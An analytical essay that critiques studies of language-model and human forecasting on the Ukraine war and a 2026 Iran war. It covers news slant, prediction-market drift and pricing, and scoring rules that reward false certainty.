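The models in Nemkova's tests relied on fixed beliefs about countries and had little or no news to correct them. A model with plenty of news may instead make forecasts that reflect any slant in the coverage. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, tried to measure this for the war in Ukraine. They collected 111 Polymarket questions from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five were about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. Four models made about 93,000 forecasts of the market price between six hours and seven days ahead.

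The researchers varied what each model could read. The table shows how far the models' errors in week-ahead forecasts on territorial questions were above or below the error from repeating the current price. A minus sign means the model did better.

| What the model saw | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market details and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% | −10.4% |
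| The same, plus a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% | −8.2% |
| Market details, price and English news | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% | −9.6% |
| Everything in English: chart, news, war map, traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% | −9.4% |
| The same, plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% | – |

The English news consisted of 16,457 articles, 89% of them from Western media. The Ukrainian material included defense news, the General Staff's daily casualty reports, and 47,009 posts from 16 Telegram channels, several of them run by serving or reserve soldiers.

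All three ordinary models did worse with the full English material than with the price alone. The control model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had training data that ran past the dates when the questions resolved and so contained many of the answers. It beat the current price regardless of which material it was given.

### How large was the slant?

Khandoga and colleagues measured slant as the average gap between a model's forecast of Russian capture and the market price a week later. Each row for the full material is the sum of its published components.

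| Percentage points above the later price | Flash | Pro | GPT-5-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Effect of the English material | +0.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| With the English material | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Effect of the Ukrainian sources | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| With both | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The English material had a statistically significant effect on Pro and GPT-5-mini but not on Flash (p = 0.066). When the material shifted a forecast toward capture, the shift was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The control model's shifts were wrong 72% of the time, even though it had information on most of the outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the text rather than the models.

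The slant accounts for only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error.

### Would an upward push be wrong anyway?

Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes," and the price of a contract that resolves "no" has to fall to zero eventually. Khandoga and colleagues nevertheless compare the 64% to 72% with 50%, as if prices were equally likely to rise or fall.

Like any forecast on a deadline question, a fair price falls while nothing happens. If a town has a 10% chance of falling within 30 days, at a constant daily risk, the right price after a quiet week is 7.8%. The town has only about a 2.4% chance of falling during that week, so the price would usually drop slightly and occasionally jump to 100%. Someone who always predicted a rise would be wrong about 98% of the time, even though the price was never too high. Real prices also respond to news, so they rise more often than this, but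 there is no reason to expect them to rise half the time.

None of the paper's appendices reports how often prices rose over a week regardless of what the models forecast, which is the figure the comparison needs. If prices rose about 28% of the time, pushes that had nothing to do with events would be right about 28% of the time. Flash was right 28.1% of the time, GPT-5-mini 29.1% and the control model 27.9%. Such similar rates, from models with such different knowledge, are what falling prices alone would produce. (Pro was right 36.3% of the time.)

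Two of the paper's other checks are inconclusive. The first uses a model's forecast only when it predicts a fall, and otherwise repeats the current price. Under this rule, Flash's error was 3.4% lower than the current price's. Khandoga and colleagues take this as a sign that the downward forecasts contained real information, but predicting falls also reduces error when most prices are falling. The second check reverses the questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a town. This reverses the drift too, because the price of failure rises whenever the price of capture falls.

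The drift also affects the 2.0-point slant that the models showed without news, because a forecaster who repeated today's price would seem slanted toward capture if prices then fell. But the drift cannot explain the effect of the English material. Each model's forecasts with and without that material are compared with the same later price, so the price cancels out of the difference between them. English material made Pro and GPT-5-mini expect more Russian captures, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence from the 64% to 72% figures.

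### Prices and outcomes

Khandoga and colleagues compared the models with Polymarket prices because three "yes" outcomes are too few to test a model on. They acknowledge that these prices overstated the likelihood of Russian captures by an average of 3.5 points, so they reason that the models' true slant is probably larger than measured. If both averages hold, the models given English material were nearly 7 points too high.

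The paper also notes that the English material brought the models' slant to 3.4 points, close to the market's 3.5. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a gap from the market price and the second is a gap from the outcome. A model that agreed with the market would score about zero on the first.

The 3.5-point gap is less certain than it looks. If every question counts equally, 4.6% of the 65 questions ended in a capture, and the average price was about 8.1%. Two or three more captures would have closed the gap. Even if the prices were right, three or fewer captures would occur about one time in five, by a rough calculation that gives every question the average price. Khandoga and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million, but they treat 382 price readings from the 65 questions as independent.

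Other studies give better evidence that prices like these are too high. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades. Political contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 16% on average when each contract counted equally, and 46% when each dollar did. Buyers who pay 8.1 cents for contracts that pay out 4.6% of the time lose 43%, which is within that range. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that traders also overprice unlikely outcomes far from the deadline, in every subject it covers. So the market's error may have had little to do with Russia. Prices on unlikely Ukrainian gains would help test this, because traders with a general taste for long shots should overprice those too.

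A few of the outcomes might also be wrong. Polymarket settled many of these questions using maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. According to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, someone edited the map on November 15, 2025, to show a false Russian advance on the town of Myrnohrad, just as a bet on its capture was resolving. ISW (2025) confirmed the unauthorized edit and said it had removed the change before the next day's work began. Khandoga and colleagues do not say whether that bet is among their 65. If one of the three captures they counted were false, the market's overstatement would rise from 3.5 points to about 5.

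### Slanted news, or just news?

The English material included a war map and traders' comments as well as news. For Pro, adding news to the price raised the error measure by 2.4 points, while adding all the English material raised it by 12. For Flash and GPT-5-mini, news alone accounted for about 60% of the increase. The paper reports the slant only for all the material combined, so some of the shift toward predicting capture may have come from the map or from the comments of traders, many of whom had money on the outcome.

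Any news might raise a forecast, because reporters write more about what is happening than about what isn't. In ordinary runs in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), small models' average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, and balanced articles raised it too. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, two of three models became more likely to mistake a stable situation for a changing one when they received every update on a question instead of only the latest.

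The diplomatic questions provide some evidence against the idea that extra text of any kind harms forecasts. English material did not make forecasts worse on these questions, and Flash's improved slightly (p = 0.03). But the paper does not report how often the diplomatic questions resolved "yes" or which way the news pushed the forecasts. The results may also differ simply because English-language reporters know more about negotiations than about which town will fall next.

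Khandoga and colleagues also analyzed 444 of the models' written explanations for slant. "Advance into" appeared 77 times near mentions of Russia and never near mentions of Ukraine. "If Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, and "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared. These counts are weaker evidence of slant than they seem, because Russia was in fact the side advancing. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Makes Biggest Territorial Gains in 2025* (2026) gives an AFP estimate that Russia took more than 5,600 square kilometers in 2025, or 0.94% of Ukraine. A model that relied too heavily on this pattern would have trouble in 2026. Russia's daily gains in the first four months of that year were less than a third of what they had been a year earlier, and in April it lost ground overall, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026).

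Accurate reports of an advance can still lead to a bad forecast. One Polymarket contract, described in Struct's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30*, paid out only if ISW's map showed the entire municipality under Russian control by the deadline. An accurate article about Russian troops entering the town's outskirts would be weak evidence that this would happen. Forecasts that cited ISW got the direction of the price right 50.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the rest. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that ISW's detailed coverage of offensives makes capture seem closer, though they caution that models may simply have cited ISW more on hard questions.

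One diplomatic question shows a gap in the models' knowledge unrelated to Russian advances. The three ordinary models gave a 91% to 95% probability that President Zelensky would wear a suit before June 2025, while the control model gave 33%. The ordinary models' explanations predicted that he would dress formally for a papal funeral, but he had not worn a suit since the invasion, as a deliberate political statement.

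### Did more reasoning help?

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro share training data, according to Khandoga and colleagues, but Pro reasons at greater length. Without news, Pro was less slanted than Flash. Adding English-language news shifted Pro by 2.4 points and Flash by 0.5, leaving Pro the more slanted. The researchers conclude that deeper reasoning amplifies the slant, and that choosing a cautious model can matter more than improving its sources.

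They concede that this is a single comparison. The two models may differ in more than the length of their reasoning, so a fairer test would run one model at several reasoning settings, as Wilson did on Metaculus, where longer reasoning helped. Pro's upward adjustments were right more often than Flash's, but they were so much larger that they hurt its forecasts more.

### The language of the question

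Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT, Claude and Gemini models rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The answers leaned most toward Ukraine in the languages of countries that had sent it the most aid for their size. But software did the translations, and a model might give middling ratings in Sango just because it understands the language poorly.

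The earlier *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that models rarely changed their position on disputes between countries when the language changed. This is compatible with Chupilkin's result, in which models favored Ukraine in every language and only the strength of the preference varied. Studies of individual texts and claims also find an effect of language. In *The Language You Ask In* (2026), Smirnov got different political readings of the same Ukrainian document from Russian and Ukrainian prompts. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian and found that the prompt's language changed their answers in ways the adaptation did not predict.

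Training data is one likely source of these differences. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers are more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. A company can also build in the slant directly. An author in the Kyiv Independent reports that Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin claims in its answers to six of seven questions in Russian and refused to answer six of the same seven in English.

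However, a model that sides with Ukraine on who is to blame can still overestimate how many towns Russia will take, just as many Western analysts who sided with Ukraine expected Kyiv to fall. An older study, *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023), comes closer to testing forecasts because it asked for numbers. It found that GPT-3.5 gave airstrike death tolls about 27% lower when asked in the attacker's language. The language of a question may also hint at what the person asking believes, which can change the answer independently of any slant in the news.

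### Adding sources from one side

Adding Ukrainian sources reduced the slant in all three ordinary models, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. It also reduced their average error, but the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10 to 0.37). With Ukrainian sources, Flash did better on 37 of the 65 territorial questions and Pro on 32. All three models still did worse than they had with only the market details and the price. On the diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian sources raised Flash's and Pro's errors by nearly 6%.

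The small effect may reflect how models handle conflicting reports. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory facts, usually in different languages, among up to 25,000 words of news and asked 12 models about them. GPT-5.2 gave only one of the two answers in 2,385 of 2,400 tries with the longest texts. The models tended to ignore Russian text and to favor text in the language of the question. The study did not test Ukrainian, but a model that receives an English question along with English and Ukrainian reports may also follow the English ones instead of weighing both.

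Khandoga and colleagues used only Ukrainian channels, with no Russian or neutral ones, to test the effect of those sources alone. This makes the improvement hard to interpret. Since 62 of the 65 questions resolved "no," anything that lowered forecasts of capture would have tended to help, including a source that always played down the enemy's progress. Showing that the Ukrainian sources contain real information would require a set of questions in which many towns fell, to see whether the sources raised forecasts for those towns and not for others. In the summer of 2021, adding reports from the Afghan army would probably also have lowered forecasts of a Taliban victory, and made them less accurate.

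## What officials, analysts and markets forecast for Iran in 2026

Heads of government, intelligence officials, regional specialists and traders made forecasts about the war on Iran. The deadlines for some of these forecasts have passed, so they can be scored.

### The course of the war

Protests over economic hardship spread across Iran in late December 2025 and peaked on January 8 and 9. Security forces killed thousands of people to put them down. By late January a rights group had verified more than 6,200 deaths, CTV News reported. President Donald Trump threatened to intervene, then assembled the largest American force in the region since 2003 while his envoys negotiated over Iran's nuclear program.

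The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. The opening strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases in five countries, and at energy plants and airports in the Gulf states, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). Hezbollah joined the fighting on March 2. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On March 8, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader announced it had picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

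Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire, which Trump announced on the evening of April 7 (April 8 in Iran). Talks in Islamabad failed, and on April 12 Trump announced a naval blockade. The US and Iran agreed on an interim deal on June 14 and signed it a few days later, giving themselves 60 days to negotiate a final one. The truce broke down after about two weeks, when Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on ships and retaliated, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) reports that the US struck 80 targets on July 8, when Trump said the ceasefire "is over," and that the 60 days ended on August 17 with no agreement.

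The United States and Iran were quietly negotiating again in November (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). But on December 1 Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer" (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Live Updates*). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes stalled talks in early December, with the American blockade still in force, attacks on shipping, and occasional strikes well below the intensity of March. The Islamic Republic was still in power after 40 weeks of war.

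### Forecasts before the attack

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made the boldest early forecast. On January 13, days after the protests peaked, he said he assumed that Iran's government was in its "final days and weeks," Reuters (2026) reported. On January 28 he said its end could be "a matter of weeks." He gave no probability, but if "I assume" meant a 75% chance of a fall within two months, his squared error was 0.56.

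Merz argued that a government that could hold power only through violence was finished. But the killings showed that the security forces would obey orders to fire on crowds, something American analysts had been unsure of in Iran in 1978. In January 2026, ACLED recorded lethal force against protesters in more than 140 towns and cities. The forces' willingness to fire was probably a better guide to the government's immediate prospects than its loss of legitimacy.

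About a week before the attack on Iran, the National Intelligence Council completed a classified report on what would follow. *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026), a *Washington Post* story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, cites three people familiar with the report. The council considered a narrow campaign against Iran's leaders and a broader assault on its institutions. In either case, it expected the clerics and commanders to respond to Khamenei's death by following procedures meant to preserve their power. It called an opposition takeover "unlikely." Price and Jalonick (2026), of the Associated Press, confirmed with two sources that the council did not expect American intervention to lead to regime change.

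American agencies now define "unlikely" as a 20% to 45% chance. If the council used the word that way, its squared error so far is between 0.04 and 0.20, though it apparently set no deadline. Its forecast of the succession was more impressive because it was more specific. The *Post*'s account appeared on March 7, the day before the clerics announced their choice, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome.

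Even so, the leak may make the council's record look better than it was. Officials who doubted the war had a reason to reveal the report's most skeptical findings, and the rest remains secret. The council does not appear to have considered a ground invasion or an effort to arm Iran's Kurds. Forecasts that a government will survive also usually come true, though American analysts were wrong when they made one about the Shah.

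Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, was much more hopeful. According to Ynet's *Ambitious Mossad plan to spark Iran uprising seems to fall short*, Mossad chief David Barnea told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the war that Israel could quickly help stir up opposition inside Iran, which might bring down the government. Middle East Eye's *Israel's Mossad promised it could ignite regime change in Iran, says report* adds that the promise helped Netanyahu persuade Trump. Both articles draw on a *New York Times* report published after the uprising had failed to appear. Ynet's account cites American officials, who by then had a reason to blame Mossad.

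Analysts at ACLED published their expectations on February 27, one day before the attack. ACLED's *Q&A* (2026) makes several forecasts, none with a probability:

- The risk of war was "exceptionally high." War began the next day.
- American forces looked better suited to limited strikes than to a long campaign, and would probably escalate in phases. In fact, the first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, and the bombing went on for more than five weeks.
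- Iran would try to raise the cost of an attack through missiles, strikes on American bases, disruption of shipping, and its allies. It did all four.
- War would make the government more repressive, and a rapid collapse would risk violent power struggles. The government did not collapse.
- The Islamic Republic's decline was "all but inevitable," with or without a war. Without a date, no outcome could prove this wrong.

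ACLED was therefore right about Iran's behavior and wrong about Washington's. Its analysts had warned that Trump might not follow the usual logic of escalation, but they still expected him to start small.

### How long the war would last

On March 1, Trump said the war would take "four weeks - or less" (Good Morning America, 2026), and told the *New York Times* that he had intended four to five weeks. Netanyahu said only that it would take some time (*Trump and Netanyahu reveal a timeframe to end the Iran war*, The Nation Thailand, 2026). *How long will the Iran war last?* (Sherman, 2026) collects later statements by Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth said on March 2 that the war could take "Four weeks, two weeks, six weeks," close to what Donald Rumsfeld told troops before the Iraq war. On March 15, Trump aide Kevin Hassett said the Pentagon's estimate was four to six weeks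 (*Pentagon sees Iran war lasting up to six weeks, Trump aide says*, Judson, 2026).

Trump's expected end date for the war kept moving later. Five weeks from the start would have been April 4. According to The Washington Times (2026), he told reporters on March 31 that he needed "maybe two weeks, maybe a couple of days longer," which meant about mid-April. The next day he said two to three weeks, which would have been as late as April 22.

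Whether six weeks was a good forecast depends on what counts as the end of the war. The table shows scores for someone who gave a 90% chance that the war would be over within six weeks.

| What counts as the end | Date | Weeks after February 28 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ceasefire | April 7 | 5.4 | 0.01 |
| Interim deal | June 14 | 15.1 | 0.81 |
| End of strikes and blockade | Not by December 5 | More than 40 | 0.81 |

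The first reading has some support, because the heaviest bombing stopped within six weeks. On April 20, Trump said that "from the Military standpoint" defeating Iran had taken far less than six weeks. But on March 2 he had given four to five weeks as the projection for the whole operation, and in September the Council on Foreign Relations still listed Iran's nuclear program and the Strait of Hormuz among the unresolved disputes. American warships were exchanging fire with Iran in December, which most people who heard "six weeks" in March would not have expected.

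One analyst, Byron Callan of the investor advisory firm Capital Alpha Partners, gave numerical forecasts. On March 26, he put the chance that the war would end by the end of May at 25%, that it would be settled in the fall at 45%, and that it would extend into 2027 at 35%. Ma (2026), in *The Iran war could drag into 2027, analyst warns*, reports these figures without noting that they add up to 105% and leave out the summer. The first forecast has a squared error of 0.25², or 0.0625.

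The other two remain open. If the war continues into 2027, Callan's forecasts will score 0.34 on the same 0-to-1 scale after being scaled down to add up to 100%. That is slightly worse than the 0.33 for giving the three outcomes equal chances. Even so, he took a long war seriously when the White House was still talking about weeks. He also gave a 75% chance that American troops would seize Iranian territory to reopen the strait. Xinhua's timeline of the first six months records no such operation, but he set no deadline, so that forecast can't be scored either.

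By June, forecasters had become more skeptical of good news. Two days after the interim deal, Hussain (2026) reported in *No victory, no defeat* that many analysts expected it to collapse. American strikes resumed ten days later.

### What the market expected

The longest numerical record comes from Polymarket's contract on whether the Iranian regime would fall by June 30. The regime did not fall, so the squared error is the square of the price. The prices below come from pages that tracked the market: Polyguana for mid-March, Miller (2026), in *Analyzing Iran's Leadership Change Probability by 2026*, for March 31 and April 7, Value The Markets' *Analyzing the Odds of Regime Change in Iran by June 30* for mid-April, Orrery for April 25 and May 2, and CryptoSlate for June 12. The fourth column converts each price into the 30-day risk it implies if risk is constant, calculated as 1 − (1 − P)^(30/days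 left).

| Date | Price | Days left | Implied risk over 30 days | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | 30% | 106 | 9.6% | 0.0900 |
| March 31 | 14% | 91 | 4.9% | 0.0196 |
| April 7 | 13.5% | 84 | 5.0% | 0.0182 |
| Mid-April | 6% | about 77 | 2.4% | 0.0036 |
| April 25 | 9% | 66 | 4.2% | 0.0081 |
| May 2 | 7% | 59 | 3.6% | 0.0049 |
| June 12 | 1.4% | 18 | 2.3% | 0.0002 |

The passage of time alone would have lowered the price from 30% to 25% by April 7, but it fell to 13.5%. Traders had roughly halved their estimate of the monthly risk by March 31, while the bombing was still going on. They seem to have learned from the government's survival, as the Metaculus crowd did when Kyiv held in 2022, also after starting from a high forecast.

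If the price moved in straight lines between these dates, its average squared error from mid-March to the end of June was about 0.011. That error is low, but a constant 10% forecast over the same period would have scored slightly better, at 0.010. Still, 30% may have been a fair price in mid-March, when the government had just lost its leader and was under daily attack.

Several forecasts had not reached their deadlines on December 5:

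| Forecast | When made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Barnea believes the government's fall is possible in 2026 | Reported in June | December 31 |
| 14.5% that Reza Pahlavi, the last Shah's exiled son, enters Iran | Spring | December 31 |
| 60% for a "leadership change" in Iran | April 7 | December 31 |
| Callan: 45% that the war is settled in the fall | March 26 | December 21 |
| Callan: 35% that it extends into 2027 | March 26 | December 31 |

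Israel Hayom (2026) reported Barnea's view, and the Pahlavi price comes from Value The Markets' *Analysis of Iran's Political Shift and Market Implications*. If the risk had stayed steady, 14.5% in the spring would have fallen to about 2% by early December. Miller reports the 60% figure, but it is unclear what it refers to, since Iran had already changed its supreme leader in March. Miller also refers to Ali Khamenei as supreme leader more than five weeks after his death.

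### Did the forecasts follow political lines?

Nearly all the errors made by people who had argued for the war were too optimistic. Trump and Hegseth expected it to be short, and Barnea thought it could set off an uprising. Their forecasts were part of the case for fighting, so the errors look like partisan overconfidence. Merz's forecast, made six weeks before the attack, also matched what he wanted.

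The defenses that followed resemble those Tetlock heard from his experts on the Soviet Union. Trump redefined the outcome, writing on March 30 that he was negotiating with "A NEW, AND MORE REASONABLE, REGIME" and saying on April 6, "We've had total regime change," although the new leader was the old leader's son. Mossad changed the timing and cause of the predicted uprising. By June, according to Israel Hayom, its officials were saying that Iranians would rise up only if economic pressure continued, because anger would overcome fear once the shelves were empty.

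But supporters of the war did not all agree. Netanyahu gave no timetable, and Israel Hayom's account suggests that Trump did not accept Mossad's later argument. People who did not have to defend the decision to attack were more cautious. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, told the *Washington Post* in the war's first week that no force inside Iran could confront the government's remaining power.

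This is evidence about the war's advocates, but much weaker evidence about supporters and opponents in general, because Maloney and the intelligence analysts were not campaigning against the war. A fair test would need forecasts from people who were, to see whether they exaggerated how badly the war would go as much as the advocates exaggerated its success. Callan's 75% probability of a ground operation may have been too pessimistic, but he was writing for investors rather than campaigning.

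Polymarket's traders were calmer than Merz and Barnea. At its mid-March peak in the table, the market's price of 30% was within the range that the intelligence agencies mean by "unlikely," and two weeks later it was below that range. The comparison with public figures somewhat favors the market, because reporters quote politicians when they say something striking, while a price is recorded every day.

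### Why war prices are hard to read

The contract depended on whether the "current ruling regime" still governed, which is hard to judge when a government changes without quite falling. In the spring, Value The Markets described Iran as shifting toward a military junta led by hardliners in the Revolutionary Guards. A trader could reasonably ask whether a junta that kept the clerics as figureheads would count as the same regime. When Trump announced "total regime change" on April 6, the price was 12%, so traders evidently did not expect his opinion to settle the matter.

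The risk of a disputed result can also distort the price. On June 12, a trader who was certain that the government would survive could buy a "no" contract for 98.7 cents and earn 1.3 cents by the end of the month. If she thought there was a 1% chance that the contract would wrongly resolve "yes," her expected gain fell to 0.3 cents, which left her little reason to trade. A price of 1.4% can therefore reflect some distrust of the rules even when traders put the chance of collapse near zero. Traders already had reasons to doubt how war questions are resolved, such as the unauthorized edit to the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine in 2025.

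Inside knowledge can also make market prices hard to interpret. A few officials knew when the February attack would begin, and some knew on the morning of April 7 how close a ceasefire was, even as Trump threatened that "A whole civilization will die tonight." He had said in March that "any time I want it to end, it will end," and anyone who had heard his plans could have traded on them. Such trades would make the price more accurate, but outsiders could not tell whether a jump came from a leak, a rumor or one wealthy trader's optimism. The mere suspicion of insider trading may keep honest traders away.

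Insiders have less of an advantage in predicting whether a government will fall, because nobody decides that in a meeting. The most useful secret was probably the intelligence council's report, but newspapers had published its main findings by March 7. More than a week later, the market price still implied a 30% chance that the government would fall. Either traders gave the report little weight, or they read "unlikely" as meaning about 30%.

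Trading was also thinner than the total volume suggests. CryptoSlate recorded $53.2 million in total volume by June 12, but that figure counts every past trade, while the price at any moment depends on the offers then open. In late April, according to Value The Markets, about $35,600 was traded a day, and $16,830 would have moved the price by 5 points. At that rate, one buyer spending about $10,000 could have caused the rise from 6% to 9% in the second half of April, which Value The Markets described as a rise in "perceived risk."

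The trackers also disagree about volume. Orrery recorded $231,900 on May 2, more than six times the daily figure from a week earlier. Part of the disagreement may come from counting a contract at its one-dollar face value rather than the 7 or 9 cents a buyer pays. The mid-March price was more reliable. Polyguana showed about $226,000 in offers within two cents of that price, so a small buyer could not have moved it far.

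## What five language models forecast for Iran in 2026

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked five language models to forecast the Iran war. They chose 11 moments between February 27, the day before the attack, and March 6, and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5. All five had finished training before the war, so they could not have memorized its course.

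For each question, a model received news articles published before that moment, newest first, up to about 120,000 tokens. The pool grew from 158 articles on February 27 to 1,787 on March 6, so by the end only the latest coverage fit within the limit. Each model was prompted once per question for an analysis, an answer and a probability, without access to its earlier answers. Two researchers read every response and extracted the probability. They counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote the paper, dated March 18, and allowed at least a week for each question.

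### Scores by subject

The study scores each forecast as 1 − |p − y|, where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Higher is better, and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.5. The paper lists the scores for every question but not the probabilities or outcomes. Brier scores can still be calculated from these scores, because the squared error is (1 − score)².

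| Subject | Questions | Study's score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Spread to other countries, nuclear and ground escalation | 13 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Political signals and regime dynamics | 7 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 | 0.13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models trace economic effects more reliably than they interpret ambiguous political intentions. The evidence for this is thin, since the models' Brier scores were about as good on the outbreak of the war as on its economic effects.

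The economic questions may also have been easier. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) counts 86 transits of the Strait of Hormuz on February 26, 18 on March 1 and 4 on March 2. The economic questions put to the models date from March 1 and 2, so the models were forecasting the consequences of a disruption that had already begun.

The low political score depends heavily on one question about whether the European Union or the United Nations would push for negotiations after Iran apologized to its neighbors. Four of the five models scored 0.25 or less on it, and without it the political score rises from 0.67 to 0.73. The models are unlikely to have given low odds to the UN calling for talks, so the researchers probably counted the answer as "no," which seems debatable.

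### A score that rewards false certainty

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. On the study's measure, her expected score is 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if she says 70%, and 0.70 if she says 100%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the same exaggeration raises her expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.30. Li and colleagues note that assertive estimates can inflate a model's score when they happen to be right, and they warn against using the measure to rank models. But the measure also rewards exaggeration on average, so any forecaster whose estimate isn't exactly 50% has a reason to claim certainty.

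The table shows what each model would have scored if it had rounded every forecast above 50% to 100% and every one below 50% to 0%.

| Model | Study's score | The same, with false certainty | Brier score | The same, with false certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
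| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

If the models had exaggerated their forecasts, all five would have scored better on the study's measure, but four would have had much worse Brier scores. Kimi has the best Brier score, though its lead is too small to be meaningful, and the study ranks it below Gemini and Qwen. GPT-5.4 is last on both measures.

The published scores also allow a rough check of calibration. Claude, Gemini and Qwen each had an average confidence within one percentage point of their accuracy. GPT-5.4 was 71% confident on average and right 76% of the time. Kimi was 78% confident and right 87% of the time, counting a forecast of 50% as half right. Across all five models, 44 forecasts had at least 90% confidence, and 40 of them (91%) were right, compared with about 70% for Tetlock's experts.

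This is a good result, but it covers one week of one war, and the questions favored forecasters who expected the worst. Nearly all the early questions were about whether the war would escalate, and it did. The researchers also chose the moments after the fact, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly, which favored subjects where something dramatic had happened.

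### Questions without a deadline

None of the 42 questions includes a date. One, from March 6, is whether the intensity of the conflict could begin to decrease. The models rated this unlikely and scored well, so the researchers must have counted the answer as "no," and the models' probabilities must have been between 12% and 40%. A ceasefire followed on April 7, so with a cutoff one month later the answer would have been "yes," and the models' average squared error would have risen from 0.06 to 0.60. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a different window could change some answers.

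Another problem is that many questions ask what "could" happen, and a model may reasonably give a high probability that something is possible. If the researchers counted the answer to whether the United States could deploy ground forces as "no," the scores imply forecasts of 55% to 70%.

In at least one case, a model's recorded probability does not seem to match its written answer. The researchers asked whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, which it did not do. Claude called a formal withdrawal "unlikely," yet its score of 0.34 implies a forecast of 66%. It may have been giving the probability of some milder step. Gemini argued that Iran's leaders saw the treaty as a liability and scored 0.05, so it must have given withdrawal a 95% chance.

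### Later news got in

The articles were supposed to predate each moment, but some contained later news. The paper prints all five models' answers to a question from February 28 about whether Iran would retaliate for that day's strikes. Claude gave a 95% chance of retaliation, citing a Fox News report that Iran had already struck American bases in five countries. Its answer also names Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, although the study dates the succession to March 3 and the clerics did not announce it until March 8.

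The cause was probably how the researchers collected the articles. They filtered them by publication date but took the text from the web, where news sites often update a story without changing its date. Date filters on search engines fail for the same reason. All five models received the same articles, but the other four described the strikes as something that might still happen, so they did not use the later news.

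The leak did not visibly help Claude, which scored 0.77 on the outbreak of the war, the same as Kimi and Qwen. But it weakens the study's finding that the models did not predict that Ali Khamenei's death would bring down the government. Claude's supporting answer, also filed under February 28, discusses the appointment of Khamenei's son as his successor, which is good evidence that the state was still working.

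### War, rebellion and unrest

On February 27, the five models estimated a 75% to 90% chance that the United States would strike Iran, and it did so the next day. The articles may have influenced these estimates, since Qwen's reasoning quotes a February 18 report that put the chance of military action at 90%.

The models also gave a 36% to 65% chance that Washington would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Each model's two answers add up to between 126% and 140%. Both outcomes could happen, because a government can negotiate first and bomb later, and the word "could" encourages high estimates. Still, the pattern resembles Friedman's finding that officials overestimated the likelihood of whichever possibility a question named.

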